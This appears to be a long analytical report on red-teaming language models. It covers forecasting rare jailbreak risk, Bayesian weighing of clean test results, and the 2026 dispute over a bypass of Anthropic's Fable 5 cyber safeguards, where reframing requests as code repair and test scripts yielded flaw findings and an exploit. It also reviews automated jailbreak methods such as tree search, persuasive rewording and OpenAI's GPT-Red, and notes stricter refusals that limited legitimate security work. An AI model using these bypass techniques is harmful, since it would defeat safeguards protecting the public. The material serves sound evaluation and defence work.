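Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. If Q is this probability threshold, the tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln Q by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold steps at the same ratio give 3.9, so the best of 100,000 requests should succeed about 2% of the time. An attacker who sent that request 50 times would have roughly a 64% chance of getting the answer. The developer would have estimated this from 1,000 requests that probably never produced a harmful answer.

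Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, they forecast the risk from the single most dangerous request to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error in those settings was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts missed badly, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

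Most of these tests targeted one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to measure but isn't quite what a developer cares about. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

The method gets around the problem of sample size, but it still assumes that later requests come from the same population as the test requests. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and simulated attackers who did not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust to the model. A forecast from 1,000 crude requests predicts the results of 100,000 crude requests, but a single clever request can make it irrelevant.

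### How far a clean result should move a belief

Everyone brings some prior opinion to a clean result, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call a system robust if nobody in the expected attacker population can break it, and let *d* be the chance that the red team would have found a break if there was one to find. A robust system always gives a clean result, and a breakable one gives a clean result with probability 1 − d. So

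odds of robustness after the test = odds before × 1/(1 − d)

Suppose a system had a 5% chance of being robust before the test, or odds of 1 to 19. If the team had a 90% chance of finding a break in a system that isn't robust, finding none multiplies the odds by 10. The odds become 10 to 19, or about a 34% chance that the system is robust. If the team had only a 30% chance of finding a break, the odds become 1.43 to 19, or about 7%, which is little more than before the test.

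| Chance that the team would have found a break | Belief after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 7% | 59% |
| 90% | 34% | 91% |
| 99% | 84% | 99% |

The 2% row is the earlier example, in which 200 testers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

A second red team helps only if it could find flaws the first one missed. Suppose we initially think there is a 5% chance that a defense is secure, and each team has a 30% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. If the first team finds nothing, our estimate rises to 7%. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it rises to about 10%. If the second team only tries the same attacks as the first, it stays at 7%.

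A rough calculation supports starting from 5%. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which someone with no prior opinion, who has seen the same outcome *n* times out of *n*, gives it a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of happening next time. Contestants broke all 22 models in the 2025 Gray Swan contest, so the next model has a 23/24 chance of being broken and about a 4% chance of holding. Models from the same company share weaknesses, though, and counting the eight companies instead of the 22 models raises the chance of holding to 10%. Published breaks of research defenses also support a low starting figure, subject to selection effects in what gets published.

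The Bayesian account also helps explain why people who distrust clean results and people who measure effort often talk past each other. The claim "Nobody can break this system" has a low prior probability, and if it is false, a red team is unlikely to expose it. "Nobody can break this system in less than a day" is a more modest claim. If it were false, ten specialists working for two weeks would very probably find a break, so their failure is strong evidence for it. A clean result can therefore justify confidence in a limited claim about effort while barely raising the probability of the larger one.

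Advocates of guarantees by design in effect try to raise the starting probability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and concluded that good practice in building software is evidence that a system may have no faults at all, but not direct evidence that its failure rate is below a particular number. They thought the two kinds of evidence should be kept separate. An engineer who can read a short piece of code and see what it permits may reasonably start from 90% instead of 5%. If a team with a 30% chance of detecting a flaw then finds none, the probability rises to 93%, so most of the confidence comes from the code.

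Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who took their 1993 article to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers have since made very large tests affordable for ordinary software, and doubts about whether the tests can be trusted now matter more. Automated attacks on language models are heading in the same direction. A program can make a million attempts, but the company still has to ask whether they resemble anything a person would try.

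### What would settle it

The calculation needs two numbers, and the detection chance is one that companies could measure. One way is to have red teams attack systems with known weaknesses:

1. The company builds 20 versions of its safeguard and puts one weakness in each, for example by leaving one kind of disguise out of the classifier's training.
2. It mixes them with unaltered versions and gives them all to a red team on its usual terms, without saying which are which.
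3. It counts how many of the 20 weaknesses the team finds.

If the team finds 18 of 20, the best estimate of its detection chance is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. If we started with a 5% belief that a defense is robust, a later clean result from the same team would justify raising that belief to somewhere between 14% and about 80%. If the team had found 90 of 100, the range would narrow to between 23% and 52%. Even a fairly expensive exercise would leave a lot of uncertainty, but companies now mostly have to guess.

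Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the people who plant them can only plant what they have thought of. Evaluators could instead give a new team an old version of a safeguard that outsiders broke much later, and see whether the team finds the same break or another one. It is hard, though, to find good testers who haven't read about the original break.

*GreyZone* (2026) is a step toward measurements of this kind for automated red-teaming services. It sets 46 attack scenarios on ten independently developed agent applications, each with a written security policy, a goal for the attacker and limits on what the attacker may do. This allows different services to be tested on the same targets. The paper presents two case studies, both with a service called Promptfoo, and leaves broader comparisons and repeated runs to future work. It doesn't yet provide a detection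 rate that a buyer could use.

Developers could also track whether clean red-team results hold up after launch. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers had been proving properties of software for years, but nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Clean red-team reports have the same gap. If developers published each clean result with the number of testers and hours behind it, and later reported whether anyone had broken that version, a regulator could see what share of clean results had held. If 30 of 40 safeguards with clean reports broke within a year, that figure would be more useful to the regulator than any limit calculated from the size of the team.

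## What counts as a break? The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A regulator would have to decide what counts as a break before it could tally how many clean red-team results had held. In June 2026, a dispute over that question led the US government to force Anthropic's newest model off the market three days after launch. Anthropic had announced that testers found no universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got the model to find software flaws it had at first refused to look for, and officials treated this as proof that the safeguards had failed.

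### What Anthropic claimed at launch

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected partners who use it to find and patch flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing its hacking ability.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cybersecurity safeguard uses a probe to read the model's activations in every conversation. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Opus 4.8 is much less capable at hacking. In a test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 8.8% of trials, while Mythos 5 without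 safeguards succeeded in 88.4%.

On launch day, Anthropic said that its external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that UK AISI had made progress toward one during a brief period of testing. On June 12, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total on testing. The system card breaks down some of this testing.

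| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some multi-step tasks in part |
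| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, no universal jailbreak |

The 1,000 hours therefore went mostly into attacking an older model behind similar safeguards. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts. The estimate works out to 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably quick resubmissions. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker could. Anthropic itself lists these limits.

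The claim also depends on what "universal" covers. On launch day Anthropic said that outside red teams had found no universal jailbreak *on long-form agentic tasks*, meaning hacking jobs in which the model takes many steps with tools. UK AISI's first jailbreak got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and someone who counted single answers might already have called it universal. Anthropic reasonably concentrates on long tasks because it thinks they are what makes widespread abuse possible. But on June 12 it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without limiting the claim to long tasks.

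Anthropic made a more modest and more testable claim in the system card. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. UK AISI's red-teamers had worked for about that long when they reported partial success. They warned that their results were interim and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

### The withdrawal

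Shortly after launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of outputs on hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that a persistent user can often talk a language model out of refusing, but that this doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately.

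The Amazon report had much larger consequences. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about a bypass they had found while stress-testing Fable 5. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

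The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the officials disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and didn't explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

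### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has helped negotiate export controls on hacking tools. After reading it, she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to repair the code and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test the repairs.

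Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The same file could be described as either a demonstration exploit or a script that checks a repair, since such a script often has to try to trigger the flaw too.

Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and says that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It lists eight models for the demonstration exploit, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

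### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so what is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from unnamed officials. Some told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because they don't reach the level that Mythos set.

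Officials also thought that Anthropic had reacted badly. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access, but dismissed the problem as isolated. Politico reported that officials described the controls as a last resort, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

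Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that other models could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris objected that asking a model to repair code and test the repair is ordinary defensive work. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export limits on AI models may be justified, criticized the lack of a transparent process and questioned whether hostility toward Anthropic had played a part.

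The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the list that the administration had approved for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The order is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

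The officials have a better argument than the fact that someone bypassed the safeguards. They were worried about the model behind them, which Anthropic itself says can write exploits that its other models can't. The Amazon researchers tested known and planted flaws, which weaker models also find, so their test couldn't show whether the same rewording would get Fable 5 to find much harder flaws. Anthropic's comparison shows that the reported results were harmless, but not what else the technique could have done. The report was a day old and that question was unanswered, so asking for a short pause was defensible.

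The demand that reportedly followed is harder to defend. Herrera and Nolan report, citing press accounts, that officials insisted on safeguards that nobody can bypass, while many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to December 2025, which supports the experts. As Anthropic argued, a rule that counts any bypass as a failure would halt new releases across the industry.

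### Return, and what outsiders confirmed

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier trained to block the behavior described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Most of the evidence in the dispute came from one of the parties to it.

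| Claim | Who made it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found no universal jailbreak before launch | Anthropic | UK AISI's findings, printed in the system card, agree for long tasks |
| The Amazon technique gave only routine defensive help | Anthropic | Moussouris read the report and agrees |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, from its own tests | The open letter agrees, but Moussouris says that other experts hadn't read the report |
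| The bypass reached dangerous abilities | Unnamed officials | Moussouris disagrees |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of uses of the technique | Anthropic | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them very strong, according to Anthropic |

Moussouris is the main outside witness on the report, and Anthropic chose her. She told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

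UK AISI provided the most useful independent evidence, partly because its findings weren't entirely favorable to Anthropic. There may be less such evidence in future. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test the successor, Mythos 5.1, before its release.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's main argument that the bypass was minor depends on its safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose.

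Suppose a company's classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly an attack), and the company considers anything above 60 dangerous. If it blocked only requests above 60, an attacker could get a dangerous request through by disguising it so that its score drops from 65 to 55. The company instead blocks everything above 30, and the requests between 30 and 60 form the safety margin.

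Now an attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points. A request that scored 45 drops to 25, and the model answers it. A request that scored 75 drops to 55, and the classifier still blocks it. The attacker has bypassed the classifier but gained only an answer the company didn't consider dangerous.

The burden falls on customers whose harmless requests score between 30 and 60. Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin or sometimes into ambiguous requests, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It considers all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor.

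This is convincing for finding the flaws, but less so for the one demonstration exploit. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, sorting requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which Fable 5 should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network for a security test. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Fable 5 should block it because it can't tell who is asking.
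- **Low-risk dual use**, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of the margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and fixing simple or known flaws.

Most of what Moussouris describes belongs in the last two groups, but a demonstration exploit arguably belongs in the second, which Anthropic means to block. Anthropic's defense is that every model it tested could write the same exploit. That is a good reason to think the output did no harm. But someone who judges a bypass by which rule the model broke, rather than by what an attacker gained, can reasonably say that the safeguard failed once.

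The new classifier's 99% score also overstates the improvement, because it measures performance against only one known technique. Peng and colleagues found that this kind of repair works much better against the original attack than against variants. Blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the repair barely reduced what attackers can do.

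Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Moussouris had predicted this in June. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that organizations without access to Mythos are now worse protected, while attackers can use foreign and openly available models.

Anthropic can shrink a margin later. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes after which the biology classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

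### Grading a jailbreak

Along with its list of blocked uses, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
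- **Breadth** is how many different tasks or targets the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

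The sum of the scores sets the initial level. Assessors may raise it, for example when no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, the finding is CJS-0 and assessors do not score the other three.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that led to the same discovery today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

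In the scale's terms, the two sides disagreed about the Amazon technique's capability gain. The technique was simple, so it would probably score high on discoverability. It worked on more than one flaw, so it would get some credit for breadth. It took several manual steps, which lowers its weaponization score. But on Anthropic's evidence the capability gain is 0, so the other scores don't count. If officials were right that the technique reached Mythos-level abilities, the other scores would push it well up the scale. The whole rating depends on one comparison with other models, which in this case the developer ran itself.

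Like the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues, the scale also has a moving baseline, so the same jailbreak of Fable 5 would get a lower rating as rivals release poorly guarded models. A score also reflects only what someone has demonstrated so far, so a technique that a researcher tries only on easy targets will get a low rating even if it would work on hard ones. The draft would be better if it required assessors to test a technique on harder tasks before giving it a CJS-0.

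### Did the bypass refute the red team?

Anthropic's main claim was that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and a narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict that. The system card had already reported narrow ones, including two from the public bounty. Trajectory Labs' exploit for a Firefox flaw looks more serious than anything in the public descriptions of the Amazon report, although it took days of expert work and a custom program.

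The bypass is also weak evidence about whether a universal jailbreak exists. Suppose someone had a 95% chance of finding a narrow bypass in the first week, whether or not the safeguards had a universal weakness. Finding one then wouldn't change the odds that such a weakness exists. A narrow bypass may be somewhat more likely if there is a universal weakness, since a safeguard that fails against simple rewording could be weak elsewhere. But Fable 5 let through a request for repairs partly because Anthropic wants it to repair code.

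The episode exposes a gap in the tests. Anthropic built its test tasks around offensive work, such as developing ransomware and compromising a target system, but Amazon's researchers got their result by asking for defensive work. A red team that works only from a list of attacks may never try defensive requests, so its failure to find a break wouldn't show how the model handles them.

Anthropic also made the misunderstanding more likely. Its headline figures were 1,000 hours and zero universal jailbreaks, and readers had to go to the system card to learn that narrow jailbreaks existed and that most of the bounty effort had gone into another model. Nontechnical officials could easily have heard "nobody can break this" and taken the Amazon report as proof that the company had been wrong or dishonest. Anthropic did say at launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible,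 but people seem to have remembered the headline figure instead.

A claim of a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 followed in July 2026. It remains unconfirmed, and FAR.AI's tests that month found none, though they used a fixed set of attacks. Even if the claim is true, the launch statement wasn't false, because it covered only what testers had found by then. A universal jailbreak would matter far more than the Amazon report to anyone deciding whether the model is safe to sell. If the finder recorded how long the work took, that time could also be compared with the system card's estimate of several days.

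### Evidence that would settle it

The central factual question about the Amazon technique was whether it gave access to abilities that other models lack. An experiment could answer that:

1. An evaluator collects tasks that Mythos 5 usually completes and Opus 4.8 usually doesn't. The Firefox test is one candidate, with success rates of 88.4% and 8.8%.
2. The evaluator runs the same tasks on Fable 5 with the reported technique, adapted to each task with a fixed amount of effort, and gives every model the same number of tries.
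3. If Fable 5 succeeds about 9% of the time, the technique provides no more than Opus 4.8 does. If it succeeds close to 88% of the time, the safeguard has failed for that kind of task.
4. The evaluator repeats this for other kinds of task, such as moving through a network or writing malware, to measure breadth.

CAISI or UK AISI could run such a test and publish the scores but not the technique. That would be better than relying on the developer, the company that reported the bypass, or an expert either of them chose. The test might also be fast enough to be useful, since UK AISI got its first results on Fable 5 within hours of getting access.

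The fourth step needs a threshold. Anthropic's system card calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, while FAR.AI requires it to unblock 75% of the requests in one domain. Either threshold would work if the developer committed to it before testing and published the scope of the task list, whether single answers count, and how many attempts an attacker gets. The developer should also report how many hours testers spent on the actual product.

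Even if everyone agreed on these terms, officials could accept that a bypass is narrow and still decide that a model as capable as Mythos 5 shouldn't be sold with a safeguard that experts may break in a week. That is a judgment about acceptable risk, and the order might have been easier to defend if the government had presented it that way.

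## How long does a red-team result stay valid as attackers automate?

Suppose a company and its critics agree on what counts as a break, and in June a red team reports finding none. By November the company sells a newer model with changed safeguards, and attackers have tools that the June testers lacked. The report still accurately describes the system tested in June, but its value to someone deciding in November depends on how much the attacks and the system have changed. During 2026 both changed a good deal within months.

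### An automated attack on two well-defended systems

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the method beat two of the strongest safeguards in public use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. People had attacked Constitutional Classifiers for more than 3,700 hours and found only one fully successful jailbreak. The institute believes that no automated attack had beaten that system before, and that none had beaten GPT-5's classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

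The institute scored the attacks on questions about biological misuse that were not used in developing them. It used a rubric to check each answer for specific technical details.

| Safeguard | Query fees | Queries | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | about $330 | 660,000 | 25.5%, or 68% with some extra prompting | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra prompting |
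| GPT-5's input classifier | about $210 | 800,000 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

An attacker with the finished tool would pay a few hundred dollars to beat a safeguard that had taken a crowd 3,700 hours, even if the classifiers were no weaker than before. The seven hours that Davies reported for one model could become outdated in the same way, since that figure describes what a skilled person needed in 2025.

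Most of the cost, though, is expert labor, which the few hundred dollars don't include. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute has withheld parts of the algorithm, the attack texts and the code. In Schechter's terms, the ceiling on the cost of breaking these classifiers is now a few months of expert work plus a few hundred dollars, and it would fall to little more than the few hundred dollars if someone published a working copy.

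The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans. If a company's classifier flagged half of 800,000 queries and the company closed an account after 100 flags, an ordinary attacker would use up 4,000 accounts. The attack is therefore better evidence about the classifiers than about a live product whose staff watch for abuse. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the method, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the results before publication, and both have developed countermeasures against the method.

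### Fixed attacks and attacks that respond

An attacker can also get past a test built on old attacks with simpler methods. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to malware. An openly available model with its safety training removed wrote the attacks, and no human expert took part. Five judge models from different vendors then read every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

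He used four kinds of attack. Fixed disguises apply the same ready-made transformations, such as an encoding, to every request. In persuasive rewording, the attacking model rewrites the request once to include a plausible justification. In repeated rewording, it rewrites the request again after each refusal. A tree search develops several rewordings at once and drops the weak ones.

| Kind of attack | Uses the target's replies? | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5 |
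|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Repeated rewording (part of the list only) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The table makes the gap between fixed and iterative attacks look larger than it is, because Franco counted each of the six disguises tried on a request as a separate attempt but a whole tree search as one. On Opus 4.8, the disguises succeeded 80 times, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1%. Tree search broke 667, which is at least eight times as many, while the percentages suggest fifty times. On Fable 5, tree search broke at least 23 times as many requests as the disguises did.

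Feedback from the target probably explains only part of the difference. Roughly half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first of its three steps, before the attacker could learn much from refusals. Having a model write fresh wording for each request is enough to beat a fixed template.

Franco's results are consistent with the private bounty on Fable 5, whose participants found no jailbreak. That bounty was about hacking, and his tree search and persuasion attacks together succeeded on only 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts. Most of what his attacks extracted from Fable 5 concerned subjects that Anthropic guards less heavily, such as misinformation. His tests also left out parts of a full product, such as output filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates further. But the judges saw only answers that a simpler scorer had already flagged, so the attacks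 may have succeeded more often than he counted.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) shows the effect of extra rounds more directly. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks an agent run by another. The attacker can read the agent's earlier replies and change its approach, while the agent treats each message as new. Counting only the attacker's first message, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the defending model.

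Some of that rise would occur even if the attackers learned nothing between tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen will succeed 14% of the time, so the attackers may have gained as much from the number of tries as from studying the replies. Testing only first messages would have misled a company in either case.

Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A clean result from testing with one attacking model may therefore stop being valid as soon as someone attacks the same system with a different one.

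### When the developer owns the attacker

Developers can automate too. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI built it because human red-teaming doesn't scale and because the company's latest models already score near the top on the usual robustness tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between versions.

GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve against each other. (One of the researchers is Nasr, whose team broke the 12 published defenses.) Press accounts by SiliconANGLE and IT Brief UK describe the process roughly as follows:

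1. GPT-Red sends a target model a prompt, reads the response, and tries again, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work.
2. In parallel, OpenAI trains the defending models to resist the attacks and still finish their original tasks. Without that second condition, a defender could win by refusing everything.
3. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. This training is closer to the adversarial training that held up for image classifiers than to the training on prepared attacks that Nasr and colleagues defeated, which gives some reason to expect GPT-5.6 to do better.

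OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios and human red-teamers in 13% (ThreatCluster, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red*, 2026). It also reports that training against GPT-Red cut GPT-5.6's failures on the hardest benchmark by a factor of six, and that GPT-Red's direct injections now work 0.05% of the time (gmagazine, *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*).

The 0.05% figure should count least, because it measures GPT-5.6 against the opponent it trained with. The comparison with people depends on how many tries each side had, and a program can make far more than a person can. The sixfold improvement is more informative if the benchmark contained attacks that GPT-Red didn't write. OpenAI concedes that people are still needed for attacks that use images or take several turns.

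Outsiders can't repeat these measurements because OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) notes that Jessica Ji, a researcher at the center, commented on the system for *MIT Technology Review*, but her comments are not an independent test. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol the same month and found no universal jailbreak, but jailbreak results can't verify a claim about prompt injection.

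Even if GPT-Red is weaker than OpenAI claims, automation makes repeated testing affordable. At UK AISI's prices, running its attack on ten candidate versions of a classifier would cost a few thousand dollars in query fees. Unlike an outside attacker, a developer can also read the classifier's confidence scores and doesn't risk having its accounts banned. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI was already using automated red-teaming by December 2025 to find and patch flaws in its browser agent.

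Rerunning old attacks on each new version, which engineers call regression testing, is the useful test that takes the least effort. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an unchanged public jailbreak for its predecessor, so DeepSeek apparently did not run this test or did not act on the result.

Running the same test on two versions also measures progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The figures and the test are both OpenAI's own, but the two results are at least comparable.

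### New versions can be weaker

Several releases have been less robust than the one before, so a clean result on an old version does not set a minimum for later versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in the first tests both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, whose robustness OpenAI had praised eleven weeks earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He describes the problem as partly mitigated.

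A customer would therefore have been wrong to assume that the September results for GPT-6 Astra covered its successor. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, which supports repeated testing. According to Infobae, OpenAI accepts that the stricter refusals used to fix the problem limit some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

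The same release was stronger in another respect. OpenAI had an automated attacker try to recover the private reasoning a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the drop.

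Franco found similarly mixed results when he added Claude Fable 5.1 to his study. He ran two kinds of attack, tree search and persuasion, in full against all three models. Their combined success rate was highest against the newest model, at 8.19% for Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. About two-thirds of the increase over Fable 5 came from persuasion, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. But on requests that endanger children, tree search succeeded only about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

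A difference in answer rates complicates the comparison. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attacks, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the attacks that got an answer, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than when unanswered attacks are counted. For persuasion, the figures are 0.7% and 9.5%, so answering more often doesn't fully explain why Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to it.

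Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model by the time he tested Fable 5.1. He argues that this explains little, partly because the gap in tree search disappears among answered attacks, but his own figures of 9.7% and 12.1% contradict that. His better argument is that a stronger attacker should not have done worse on child safety. He treats the direction of the change as reliable and its size as uncertain, which seems right.

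Refusing more often can also hide a weakness. A model that declines almost everything suspicious will score well, even if it is no harder to manipulate when it does answer. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 worked partly by making the models refuse more, so a better score afterward would not by itself show that they had regained their lost resistance.

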